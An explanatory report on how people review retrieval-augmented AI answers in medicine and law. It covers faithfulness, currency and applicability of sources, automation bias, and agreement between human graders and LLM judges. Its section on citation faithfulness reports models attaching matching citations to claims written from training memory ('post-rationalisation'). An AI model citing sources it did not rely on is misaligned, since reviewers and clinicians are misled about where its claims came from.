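# Human review of retrieval-augmented text: judging whether sources are current, applicable and faithfully represented

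## What the reviewer is given and what has to be judged

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system searches a collection of documents, the corpus, for passages that bear on a question, and a large language model writes an answer from those passages and cites them. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, list clinical question answering, trial screening and triage among its medical uses. They also give the usual reasons for adopting it, which are that the model can draw on documents newer than its training data and that people can supply sources they consider authoritative.

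Because the answer carries citations, a person can check it, and organisations often ask someone to do so before the text goes into a patient's record or a legal filing. The reviewer accepts, corrects or rejects what the model wrote. This requires three separate judgements: whether the text represents the source faithfully, whether the source is still current, and whether it applies to the case at hand. Each requires different information, and the tool supplies some of that information much more readily than the rest.

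### How a retrieval-augmented answer comes about

Before anyone can ask a question, somebody has to choose the documents. Software then cuts each document into passages, often a paragraph or two long, and an embedding model converts every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the same embedding model converts it too, and the system ranks the passages by how closely their vectors line up with the question's. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

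$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert},$$

where $q$ is the vector of the question and $p$ that of a passage; a value of 1 means that the two point in exactly the same direction. The $k$ highest-ranked passages go into the prompt together with the question, and the language model writes its answer from there.

This formula uses only the wording of the question and the passage. Two editions of a guideline that share most of their sentences will get nearly the same score, whichever is in force. A passage about healthy adults can also score well on a question about a patient it does not cover. A builder can add separate filters for dates or patient groups.

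Settings vary between tools. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its file-search tool defaults to passages of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), each overlapping the next by 400, with at most 20 passages in the prompt. The tool also rewrites the user's question for the search engine, splits complex questions into several searches and reorders the results before the model receives them. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) describes retrieval as the "primary decision-making component" of such a system, because it determines which parts of the corpus the model can use. Sometimes the builder narrows the choice even earlier. In *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG* (2026), the system is limited to ten documents per question, so passages from any other document cannot reach the prompt.

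Preparation can also remove details that a reviewer would want later, so whether a reviewer can see how old a source is depends on what an engineer kept when building the index. The pipeline in *The Effect of Text Chunk Size on Retrieval-Augmented Generation Performance* (2026) removes page numbers and stray line breaks before it splits the text. The passages in *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG* keep their title and source document, but keep a timestamp only "when available". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends including the source, web address and date with every passage in the prompt, and having the model cite a source for each claim.

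### What reaches the reviewer and what stays behind

The reviewer normally sees an answer with numbered citations or links, and in some tools the cited excerpts as well. The screen does not normally show the rewritten question, the passages that ranked too low to enter the prompt, the passages that entered it but were not cited, or the date the corpus was last updated. If a document was never loaded into the corpus, the reviewer sees no sign that it is missing.

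The gap matters most when an answer leaves something out. Suppose a dosing answer contains no warning about kidney disease. The reviewer can't tell from the screen whether the corpus has no such warning, the tool ranked the warning twenty-first and passed on only twenty passages, or the model had the warning in its prompt and left it out.

Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts examine answers to 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing examination. For each question, the experts had a list of "must-have" statements, the facts that a correct answer needs, and judged which of the top 16 retrieved passages supported any of them. Only 22% of the passages did. All 16 together covered 33% of the must-have statements, so about two thirds of what a correct answer required had to come from the model's training or be missing. The models also selected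 poorly from these passages. Of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited, 41% were relevant, and it cited 49% of the relevant ones. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 43% and 28%.

Both models are now old, and the study used a single biomedical search engine, so these percentages are a poor guide to a tool bought in 2026. The researchers got better results on some harder benchmarks by filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the queries. How the experts found the gaps is still relevant. They could measure coverage because they had a list of everything the answer should contain and could read all 16 passages. An ordinary reviewer has neither the list nor the passages. The models had written their own reference lists, so the experts also had to match each entry to a retrieved passage by its title, source name, web address and context.

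A log of the queries, the retrieved documents and their versions would help the reviewer. *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends keeping one, though for debugging, evaluation and compliance, and a reviewer may never have access to it. Without the log, the reviewer has to rely on the citations to see where the text came from. Portincasa, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, warn of "apparent transparency", where citations make an answer look evidence-based although the search may have picked a source that is outdated or wrong for the context.

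### Three judgements on one dosing question

This example, including the drug and the guideline, is invented. A clinic has loaded its prescribing guidelines into a retrieval tool. A doctor asks the tool what to do for a patient whose blood pressure is still high after four weeks on 10 mg of drug D. The tool returns one sentence about raising the dose to 20 mg and cites a guideline. A pharmacist has to approve the sentence before it enters the patient's record. In each of the three versions below, exactly one thing is wrong.

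In the first version, the guideline reads, "An increase to 20 mg daily may be considered after four weeks." The tool's sentence reads, "An increase to 20 mg daily is recommended after four weeks." The drug, dose and interval are correct, but the tool has turned an option into a recommendation. This is a failure of **faithful representation**, which requires a claim to convey exactly what its cited source does, including the source's qualifications. The pharmacist can find the error by comparing the claim with the passage. This requires no knowledge of the patient and, in principle, little knowledge of medicine, though people can disagree about how far a passage supports a claim.

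In the second version, the tool keeps "may be considered", and the claim matches the passage word for word. But last spring the guideline's publisher issued a new edition that caps the dose at 10 mg, and the clinic's corpus still holds the old one. This is a failure of **currency**. A source is current if nobody has superseded, overruled or retracted it as of the date the question concerns. The pharmacist can't detect the problem by reading the cited passage, because its text did not change when the new edition appeared. They would have to check outside the document, for instance on the publisher's website.

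The third version has the right wording and a guideline in force, but the guideline covers only adults with normal kidney function. This patient's kidneys work poorly, so drug D may build up in the blood. This is a failure of **applicability**, which is whether a source covers the person, place, legal system or situation in question. To notice it, the pharmacist needs the patient's test results and the guideline's statement of scope. That statement is probably outside the cited passage, in an introduction several pages before the dosing advice. The doctor's question did not mention kidneys, so the search could easily have missed it.

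| Fault in the invented example | Is the cited passage enough? | Is information outside the document necessary? | Are facts about the case necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "May be considered" has become "is recommended" | Yes | No | No |
| A new edition has replaced the guideline | No; the old passage reads as it always did | Yes: the publisher's current edition | No, beyond the date in question |
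| The guideline covers only adults with normal kidney function | No; the scope may stand elsewhere in the guideline | No, once the whole guideline is open | Yes: the patient's kidney function |

Passing one of these judgements is no evidence of passing another. A claim can even misrepresent its source and still be true. For example, the tool might say that the 20 mg dose is recommended and cite an old edition that lists it only as an option, and the claim would be true if a new edition had made the dose a recommendation. Portincasa and colleagues describe the converse, an answer that is literally accurate but misleading because it takes the evidence out of context. Displaying the cited excerpt next to each claim is a sensible design that helps the pharmacist judge whether the source is faithfully represented, but it does little to help them judge whether the source is current or applicable.

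### Automation bias and over-reliance

The pharmacist could find all three faults by checking the guideline, the publisher's website and the patient's record, but may rely on the tool's answer instead. Researchers call this tendency automation bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses a standard definition, in which people treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect output, as when the pharmacist approves "is recommended" because the tool wrote it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the pharmacist doesn't think of the kidneys because the answer doesn't mention them. Omissions are harder to guard against in generated text because there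 is no sentence on the screen to question.

Writers often conflate over-reliance with automation bias. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automation. It is useful to distinguish that tendency from over-reliance itself, which *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats as a behaviour in which a person adopts a wrong output or delegates a task that should not have been delegated. When someone reviews a finished text, the delegation has already happened, so over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Automation bias is one possible explanation for doing so. Trust is a state of mind that may or may not lead to over-reliance, since people also accept outputs to save time. The opposite failure, under-reliance, is rejecting output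 that was right.

The cause of such an error cannot be inferred from the error alone. Alberdi (2009) objected that the word "over-reliance" can misstate the causes, and that organisations then turn to training and new procedures, which do not address all of them. In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, 120 medical students prescribed from short case descriptions, each containing one genuine prescribing error. Without any alerts, the students missed the error in 49.1% of cases. When the software failed to flag the real error and raised a false alarm about a safe drug, they missed it in 77.8%. The difference of nearly 29 percentage points can be attributed to the software. The first 49 points have other causes, probably including inexperience, but an observer who saw only the assisted group would have blamed automation for everything. The false alarms had a larger effect, raising the share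 of cases in which students withheld the safe drug from 7.4% to 64.3%.

That study concerned alerts rather than prose. Many people suspect that fluent generated text worsens automation bias because it sounds more certain than it should. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a recent narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the idea plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

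### Readers who may check and reviewers who must

Accountability also distinguishes a reviewer from a reader, though both may be looking at the same screen. A reader uses an answer for their own purposes, and can often reasonably take the risk of not opening the cited sources. A reviewer must judge the text before others rely on it, and accept, correct or reject it. Approving it without opening the sources leaves that job undone, even if everything in the text turns out to be correct.

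Rules for such tools do not always make clear whether they call for a reader, who is able to check the output, or a reviewer, whose task is to check it. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on which software is not regulated as a medical device. One of the four conditions, according to the transcript that the consultancy Innolitics published as *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), is that the maker must intend the software to enable a health professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. As worded, this condition applies to the software and requires only that the professional be able to check, as a reader can. Several examples in the same non-binding document go further and describe output that a professional should review,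 revise and finalise, which is a reviewer's task.

Reviewers also need time to check. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports the agency's position that software for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review, and notes that the agency left "time-critical" undefined. The training provider CITI Program explains in its summary that clinicians lack the time to go through the basis for the software's recommendations. The summary also lists what the FDA would like professionals to see, including the intended patient population, known limitations, and missing or odd inputs. For the invented dosing tool, that would mean stating on screen that the guideline assumes normal kidney function and that nobody has entered a kidney test.

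Requiring people to check does not ensure that they do. Lyell and colleagues told their students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check against a drug reference built into the system. The students therefore had a reviewer's duty to check, but they still missed more than three quarters of the errors that the software did not flag. Experiments that let participants choose whether to open the sources provide evidence about readers, and their results may not hold for reviewers who have to sign for the text.

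## Checking that the source says what the text says

The pharmacist in the dosing example could read two short texts side by side and see that the guideline's "may be considered" had become "is recommended". Researchers can measure how well people do this by giving several of them the same claim and passage and comparing their grades. Careful readers disagree more often than one might expect, and some of the disagreement starts before anyone opens a source.

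### Splitting the text and finding the passage

The reviewer first breaks the answer into claims small enough to check one at a time. Suppose the dosing tool writes, "An increase to 20 mg daily may be considered after four weeks and lowers the risk of stroke." The cited passage covers the increase but does not mention stroke. A reviewer who grades the whole sentence has to call it partly supported, and a colleague who sees that grade won't know which half failed. Splitting the sentence lets the reviewer pass the claim about the increase and fail the claim about stroke.

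A claim split from its paragraph may contain an "it" that no longer refers to anything, so Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, gave their graders the text around each claim, but only for working out such references. People also choose different claims to check. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, asked experts to pick the five to eight most important claims in a long report. The experts' choices differed from those of the LLM judge, a language model that graded the same report, so the researchers had to run a second study with the claims fixed in advance.

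The next step is to find the passage that goes with each claim, but the placement of citations can make it unclear which source supports which claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen language models answer clinical questions with citations. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put its citations at the end of the answer. If a citation counts only for the nearest claim before it, 49.6% of that model's claims had one. If a citation can count for any of the five claims before it, 86.3% did. A reviewer who finds five citations after the last sentence has to check each source against each claim, or guess. Long sources add to the work. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello studied answers that cite YouTube videos, where checking one detail can mean searching an entire recording.

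### Grading support

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023) offer a simple test of whether a passage supports a claim. The grader puts "according to the source" in front of the claim and asks whether the result is accurate. If it is, the paper calls the claim "Attributable to Identified Sources" (AIS). Suppose a guideline says that an increase to 20 mg daily "may be considered". A claim that repeats this passes, but a claim that the increase "is recommended" fails, even if pharmacists know that 20 mg is the usual next step. The test concerns the source alone, so graders have to set aside what they know about the subject.

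A yes-or-no test has no place for a sentence that is half right, so many studies use three grades. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, define them as follows:

- **Full support:** the passage backs all the information in the sentence.
- **Partial support:** the passage backs some of the information but not the rest.
- **No support:** the passage backs none of it.

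A sentence without any citation automatically gets "no support".

Faults in the middle grade vary widely in seriousness, and Zhang and colleagues sort them into four kinds. In an unsupported addition, the passage supports part of the claim, but the model has added a detail. One model wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the guideline text it quoted gave the dose and the purpose without a starting week. Strength inflation turns a weak recommendation into a strong one, as in the first version of the dosing example. Scope inflation applies a statement about one group of patients to a larger group. A causal upgrade presents an association as a cause.

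In this study, 401 claims by Claude Opus 5 were not fully supported by their sources. Of these, 347 were additions and 40 were cases of strength inflation. An added detail may still be correct when the reviewer checks the guideline, whereas an inflated recommendation misstates the sentence it cites. Both usually receive a "partial" on the three-grade scale, so a reviewer who records only the grade loses the more useful information, which is the type of error.

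### Scoring a whole answer

Researchers who compare systems need one number for each answer. Thakur and colleagues give full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Writing $s(a_i,d_j)$ for the weight that a cited passage $d_j$ earns for sentence $a_i$, they compute

$$\text{weighted precision}=\frac{\sum s(a_i,d_j)}{\text{number of citations}},\qquad
\text{weighted recall}=\frac{\sum s(a_i,d_j)}{\text{number of sentences}}.$$

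Their example answer has three sentences. The first is partially supported by its cited passage, the second is fully supported, and the third has no citation. Partial support counts as 0.5 and full support as 1, so the total is 1.5. Dividing that by the two citations gives a precision of 0.75, and dividing it by the three sentences gives a recall of 0.5.

A citation that fails to support its sentence lowers both precision and recall, while a missing citation lowers only recall. One system in the study scored 0.70 on precision and 0.45 on recall. The graders checked only the first passage cited for each sentence, so the gap comes entirely from uncited sentences, which made up roughly a third of the system's output.

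These averages help a buyer choose between tools, but they are a poor basis for approving a single answer. An answer with nine well-supported sentences and one that gives an invented dose has a precision of 0.9 if every sentence carries a citation, and the reviewer still has to find that dose.

### How often people and GPT-4o agreed

The largest of these comparisons between human and machine grading comes from the 2024 RAG track at TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, which organises shared evaluations of search systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained people to grade answers submitted by many research groups. These judges graded 45 submissions on 36 topics, taken from questions that people had typed into the Bing search engine. They read each sentence beside the first passage it cited, usually 500 to 1,000 characters long, and made 10,907 judgements.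 OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the same pairs. On 22 topics (6,742 pairs), the judges worked without seeing GPT-4o's grades. On the other 14 (4,165 pairs), they saw GPT-4o's grade first and could keep or change it.

When people graded from scratch, they gave the same grade as GPT-4o in 56% of cases. They graded more harshly, finding no support in 35% of pairs, compared with 18% for GPT-4o.

Two graders who handed out grades at random would also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa, the usual agreement coefficient for two graders, corrects for this:

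$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching grades and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each grade. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. The published counts of each grade give a chance agreement of about 34% in the from-scratch condition. Kappa is then (0.56 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.33, which is much weaker agreement than 56% suggests.

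GPT-4o nevertheless ranked the 45 submissions in much the same order as the human graders did, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) above 0.79. The two findings are compatible because a grader who is a little too generous to every submission leaves the ranking unchanged. The organisers wanted to rank systems, but a reviewer has to judge individual sentences, on which GPT-4o and the human graders differed 44% of the time.

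The researchers had an independent person grade 537 of the disagreements afresh, 15 from almost every topic, to find out who was right when the grades differed. On topics that people had graded from scratch, this person matched GPT-4o in 51% of the pairs (kappa 0.29) and the original human judge in 31% (kappa −0.03). On topics where people had seen GPT-4o's grade, the matches were 52% (kappa 0.27) and 37% (kappa 0.07).

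This result counts against the original judges, but the sample included only pairs on which they and GPT-4o disagreed. We can't infer anything from it about the larger number of pairs on which they agreed, including any where both were wrong. The result also rests on one person's judgments, and that person was more generous than either the original judges or GPT-4o. This person rated half of the pairs fully supported, whereas the original judges had found no support in 47% of them and GPT-4o had rated about half of them partially supported.

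The errors the researchers describe fit this pattern. Some human judges had not read the passage carefully and missed a statement in the middle or at the end. One judge found no support for a sentence giving the ages of the singers Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas as 19, although the passage gave the same ages. Occasionally judges marked a sentence as fully supported when the passage did not support it at all, probably because they relied on memory. GPT-4o, by contrast, sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, gave "partial" because the topic was similar, or confused related terms such as "police" and "security specialists".

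Even the corrected grades are debatable. One sentence referred to "some partners" who had reportedly taken advantage of Swift's naivety, but the supporting text was about a single boyfriend. The researchers count the human's grade of "full" as correct and GPT-4o's "partial" as a mistake, though a strict reader could reasonably agree with GPT-4o.

The researchers also had a second model, Llama 3.1 405B, grade the disputed pairs. On the from-scratch topics, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the original human judges. Two models may agree because they share the same tendencies, so a second LLM judge adds less assurance than a second careful reader would.

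### Whether the model's grade influenced the people

When people could see GPT-4o's grade, they gave the same grade 72% of the time, up from 56% when they couldn't. Kappa, calculated the same way as before, rose from about 0.33 to 0.57. The most obvious explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The published figures show how often people agreed with GPT-4o for each grade it used, which allows a closer look at this explanation.

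| GPT-4o's grade | People agreed, working from scratch | People agreed, after seeing the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 66% | 76% |
| Partial support | 33% | 59% |
| No support | 76% | 84% |

The largest rise is in the middle row, "Partial", as we would expect if reviewers were anchoring on the suggestions. This grade is the hardest to be sure of, and a person in doubt has the most reason to accept a suggestion.

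The comparison is only suggestive, because the two conditions covered different topics. GPT-4o used "partial" slightly less often on the second set, but that explains very little of the difference. If people had agreed with each of its grades as often as they did when judging from scratch, they would have matched it on about 57% of the second set. But the sets may differ in other ways that the counts don't show, such as clearer passages, simpler sentences or more careful judges.

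Even if the visible grade did cause the rise, some of the effect may have been helpful. A judge who overlooked the last line of a passage may go back and find it after seeing GPT-4o's grade of full support. Anchoring is harmful when a judge keeps a wrong grade because it was on the screen. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to randomly assign the same pairs to people with and without a visible grade, and deliberately make some of the visible grades wrong.

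Even without that experiment, an organisation can conclude that if its reviewers see the model's grade before forming their own, their agreement with the model is weak evidence that it grades well.

### Who grades more leniently

GPT-4o is now an old model. More recent studies used newer judges, and their findings conflict on whether models are more lenient than people.

In the second study by Hwang and colleagues, 15 researchers in language processing and AI graded 80 claims from deep-research reports, the long cited documents that some systems write after many searches. They read each claim beside excerpts from its sources and were to mark it as fully supported only if the sources backed every aspect of it. The LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with them on 69% of the claims and on 75% of the decisions about whether a single citation supported its claim. In 85% of the disagreements over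 claims, or about 21 of the 80 claims, the model had marked the claim as fully supported and the researcher had not. If an organisation sent its experts only the claims this judge flagged, they would not see about a quarter of all claims, even though an expert would have objected to them. Part of the disagreement came from one system, Elicit, whose claims the researchers often found confusing. Without Elicit, agreement rose to 75% for claims and 81% for citations.

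Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello found the opposite pattern with one of their judges. They collected 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video, and had three language models compare each claim with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date. The share of unsupported claims ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending on the model. GPT-5.2, the strictest, flagged 12 of the 102 claims in one human annotator's sample that the annotator had accepted. The researchers attributed this to the model's stricter use of the label "overstated", which means that a claim exaggerates the certainty or scope of its source.

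That reading may be right, but the annotator may also have missed some exaggerations. A second annotator graded 49 of the same 102 claims, and the two disagreed on about one in eight. On a separate sample, the second annotator agreed with GPT-5.2 on 94.1% of claims, compared with 82.4% for the first. The samples were matched only on the share of claims that another model had accepted, so the gap could come from differences between the annotators or between the claims.

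How lenient an LLM judge is therefore depends on the model, its instructions and the people it is compared with. To find out whether its judge is too lenient, an organisation has to test it on the organisation's own documents, using its own definition of support.

### Why agreement is so high for short quotations

Zhang and colleagues got much better agreement than TREC or Hwang and colleagues did. They wrote 222 artificial questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and asked each model to put a word-for-word quotation after every claim. A program checked that each quotation appeared in the guideline, and an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, graded whether it supported the claim. Two annotators then graded 70 of these claim-quotation pairs without seeing the judge's grades. The first annotator's results were as follows.

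| | Model: full | Model: partial | Model: neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotator: full** | 30 | 4 | 0 | 34 |
| **Annotator: partial** | 0 | 26 | 2 | 28 |
| **Annotator: neither** | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| **Total** | 30 | 30 | 10 | 70 |

The matching grades lie on the diagonal, 30 + 26 + 8 = 64, so $p_o$ = 64/70 = 0.914. For chance agreement, one multiplies the two totals for each grade, adds the products and divides by 70 squared:

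$$p_e=\frac{34\times30+28\times30+8\times10}{70^2}=\frac{1940}{4900}=0.396.$$

Kappa is then (0.914 − 0.396) / (1 − 0.396) = 0.858. In all six disagreements the annotator graded more leniently, the reverse of what Hwang and colleagues found.

This is far above the 0.33 at TREC, and the mix of grades in the sample explains little of the difference. The researchers chose the sample by the model's own grades, taking 30 "full", 30 "partial" and 10 others. At TREC's from-scratch rates of agreement, that mix would have given a match of about 53%, but these two annotators reached 91% and 89%. A better judge model may explain some of the difference, but not all of it, because the two annotators also agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.853.

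The task was probably easier. The quotations mostly averaged between 100 and 200 characters, so the annotators had no long passages in which they might miss a line. They had also written the study, knew the definitions well and had only 70 pairs to grade, while the NIST judges worked through thousands. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. The estimate is also rough because it is based on only 70 pairs.

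An exact quotation makes a claim easier to check, but it may not support the claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5-mini had the best result, at 78.3%. Longer sentences were less often fully supported because they contain more to support, but length did not explain the whole difference between models.

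The judge model searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had been given and found wording that supported most of the added details. Counting that wording would raise the share of supported claims to 85.1%. When the researchers changed their instructions to ask for a quotation that backs every point of the claim, the share rose from the original 37.1% to 54.0%. A reviewer who sees a short quotation that backs only half of a claim therefore has reason to open the guideline, since rejecting such claims outright would discard many correct statements, and accepting them because the quotation is genuine would let the unsupported half through.

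### What crowd workers can judge

Expert time is expensive, so researchers have tried paying crowd workers, who do short tasks online. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) showed 420 workers pairs of answers to the same question and asked which was better on seven qualities, including breadth, detail and how easy the answer was to follow. Five workers judged each pair.

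To measure agreement among so many people, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement they observed, $D_o$, with the disagreement that chance would produce, $D_e$:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

As with kappa, an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of raters, even when each has rated only some of the items. On an ordered scale, it can also treat ratings that are close together as a smaller disagreement than ratings at opposite ends.

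Average alpha was 0.19. It rose to 0.41 after the researchers dropped roughly the quarter of workers rated least competent, and to 0.48 after they also removed pairs of answers too similar to tell apart. Both steps raise agreement partly because of how they select the data. The software estimates a worker's competence from how well their answers fit with everyone else's, so dropping the workers it rates lowest also drops dissenters. Workers agreed most on which answer covered more ground and which went into more detail, with an alpha of 0.51 for each after both steps. When they rated one answer at a time instead of comparing two, alpha was only 0.21, even without the workers rated least competent.

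None of this shows that crowd workers can grade support. The researchers left out factual correctness and consistency with the sources, because judging them requires comparing the answer closely with its sources. Support grading also deals with one claim at a time, which is closer to the format that produced the lower agreement. Some studies have still used crowd workers for it, including Liu, Zhang and Liang's 2023 evaluation of commercial AI search engines, which reported that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the generated sentences.

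### How often human authors misquote

Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often people cite sources that do not support their claims. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) pooled 46 studies that had checked citations in medical papers against the cited works. They estimate that about 17% of citations were inaccurate and that about half of those errors were serious.

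The rate is near the top of the range that Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello found for videos, but the two are not directly comparable. Someone checking a medical paper can usually look for support anywhere in the cited article. A judge at TREC had one passage, and the judge in the study by Zhang and colleagues had a quotation. The full document can support a claim that the quotation does not. To learn whether a tool misquotes sources more often than human authors do, researchers would need the same graders to apply the same definition to both, with access to the same amount of each source.

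The human rate of citation errors matters even when the reviewer's tool cites accurately, because some citations in review articles and guidelines will be wrong. Suppose the dosing guideline attributes a benefit to a trial that did not find it, and the tool repeats the statement with a citation to the guideline. The claim passes the "according to the source" test, so the reviewer would have to open the trial itself to discover the error.

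### Whether the model used the source it cites

A cited passage can fully support a claim even if the model did not get the claim from it. Language models learn a great deal of medicine and law in training, so a model can write a sentence from what it learned then and attach whichever retrieved passage matches it best.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the model actually relied on that document to produce the statement. Faithfulness in this sense differs from faithful representation, which depends only on what the source and the generated text say. The paper calls finding a citation for an answer the model already had "post-rationalisation", and estimates that up to 57% of the citations in its experiment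 were unfaithful.

A reader can't tell from the finished text whether the model based a sentence on the cited passage, because the sentence and the passage look the same either way. Someone with access to the system could remove or alter the passage and see whether the sentence changes. Outside audits can offer only hints. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello found many claims containing precise details missing from the cited video, and suggest that the details came from the model's training. Their evidence fits that explanation, but they could not observe how the model produced the claims.

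Answers can also be correct without documented support. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, had three OpenAI models assess 97 clinical trials for risk of bias, meaning flaws in a trial's design or conduct that could distort its result. On a simplified two-way scale, the models agreed with the human reviewers in 90% to 98% of cases. But when GPT-5 checked the models' individual judgements and explanations against the trial reports, it found support for only 60% to 65% of them. GPT-5 had only five excerpts per item, so it may have missed evidence elsewhere in a report, and its own judgements were among those it checked. Even so, the difference is large enough that correct conclusions are poor evidence of sound citations.

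If the passage supports the claim, the pharmacist can approve that part of the check whether or not the model used the passage. But whether the model used it matters when someone relies on past results to predict future ones. Suppose the clinic replaces its guideline with the edition that caps drug D at 10 mg. A model that had been using the guideline should change its answer, but one that had been writing from memory may go on suggesting 20 mg and cite the closest passage it can find. A long record of matching citations would not have shown the clinic which kind of model it had.

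## Checking that the source is still current

In the second version of the dosing example, the tool's sentence matches the guideline word for word, but the guideline is out of date. The pharmacist can't discover this by comparing the two, because the guideline was written before the edition that replaced it. They have to look outside the guideline for a later edition. Asking a more careful colleague to reread the passage would help check whether the tool represented it faithfully, but not whether it is still current.

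Publishers can mark an old document after publication, for example with a banner on its web page or a "retracted" watermark. The mark helps only if the reviewer sees the publisher's live copy. If the clinic downloaded the file before the mark was added, the mark won't appear in the clinic's copy or in the passages that the software extracted from it.

### Publication dates, revision dates and validity intervals

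Suppose the publisher issued the guideline on drug D in March 2021, corrected a misprint in June 2024 and replaced the whole document in April 2026. A citation might show either of the first two dates, but the pharmacist cannot tell from either one whether the guideline is still current. The publication date shows roughly when the advice began to apply. The revision date shows that someone changed the file, but not whether they corrected one misprint or changed every dose.

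What the pharmacist needs is the validity interval, the period during which the source holds:

$$I=[t_{\text{start}},\,t_{\text{end}}).$$

A source is current for a question about date $t$ if $t$ falls within $I$. In this example the interval runs from March 2021 to April 2026, so the guideline is current for a question about a prescription written in 2025 and out of date for one written today. The start date is often printed on the document, but the end date is not, and a source still in force has no end date yet. For such a source, the reviewer can only establish that nobody has replaced it as of the day they look.

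A source's age is a poor substitute for checking what has changed since it was published. In 2024 the US Supreme Court overruled its *Chevron* decision, under which judges had deferred to federal agencies. The decision had been good law for forty years, but an article explaining it could have been only a few weeks old when it went out of date.

A retracted paper may never have been reliable, unlike a superseded guideline, which may have been the best advice of its time. Someone asking whether a treatment worked in 2015 can't rely on a 2014 paper just because the journal didn't retract it until 2018. But if the question is what a doctor could have known in 2015, the paper was part of the evidence available then.

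### When the newest source is the wrong one

The date at which a source must be current can depend on the question it is used to answer. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (Ishihara, Keyaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool to help judges with the medical side of malpractice cases, a job that Japanese courts now give to expert advisers. Under the rules the paper sets out, a court deciding whether a doctor was negligent applies the medical knowledge and standard of care at the time of the incident. To decide whether the treatment caused the harm, the court uses the latest knowledge available when oral proceedings close.

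Suppose a doctor prescribed a drug in 2019, a 2023 study showed for the first time that the drug can damage the liver, and the patient sued. The court needs the 2023 study to decide whether the drug caused the injury, and the 2019 guidance to decide whether the doctor was negligent. A tool that always chose the newest source would cite the 2023 study for both, making the doctor seem careless for not knowing about a risk nobody had yet discovered. The reviewer therefore has to work out which date each claim concerns before checking any source.

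Ishihara and colleagues propose storing when each source appeared and when it stopped being valid, but they have not yet tested this design. They add that medical knowledge rarely changes overnight, so contradictory expert views may coexist for a while. These dates are therefore clearer for statutes and guideline editions than for medical opinion.

Stored dates can also mislead if they record when a system received a document. *When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026) gives a short proof of the problem, which the dosing example can illustrate. The clinic's system first receives a guideline allowing 20 mg, then one capping the dose at 10 mg, then the 20 mg text again. The cap still applies if a colleague restored an old folder from a backup, but 20 mg is right again if the publisher withdrew the cap. The system receives the same texts in the same order in both cases, so any fixed rule that uses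 only the texts and their order must give the same answer, which will be wrong in one of them. Telling the cases apart requires knowing whether anyone with authority changed the advice.

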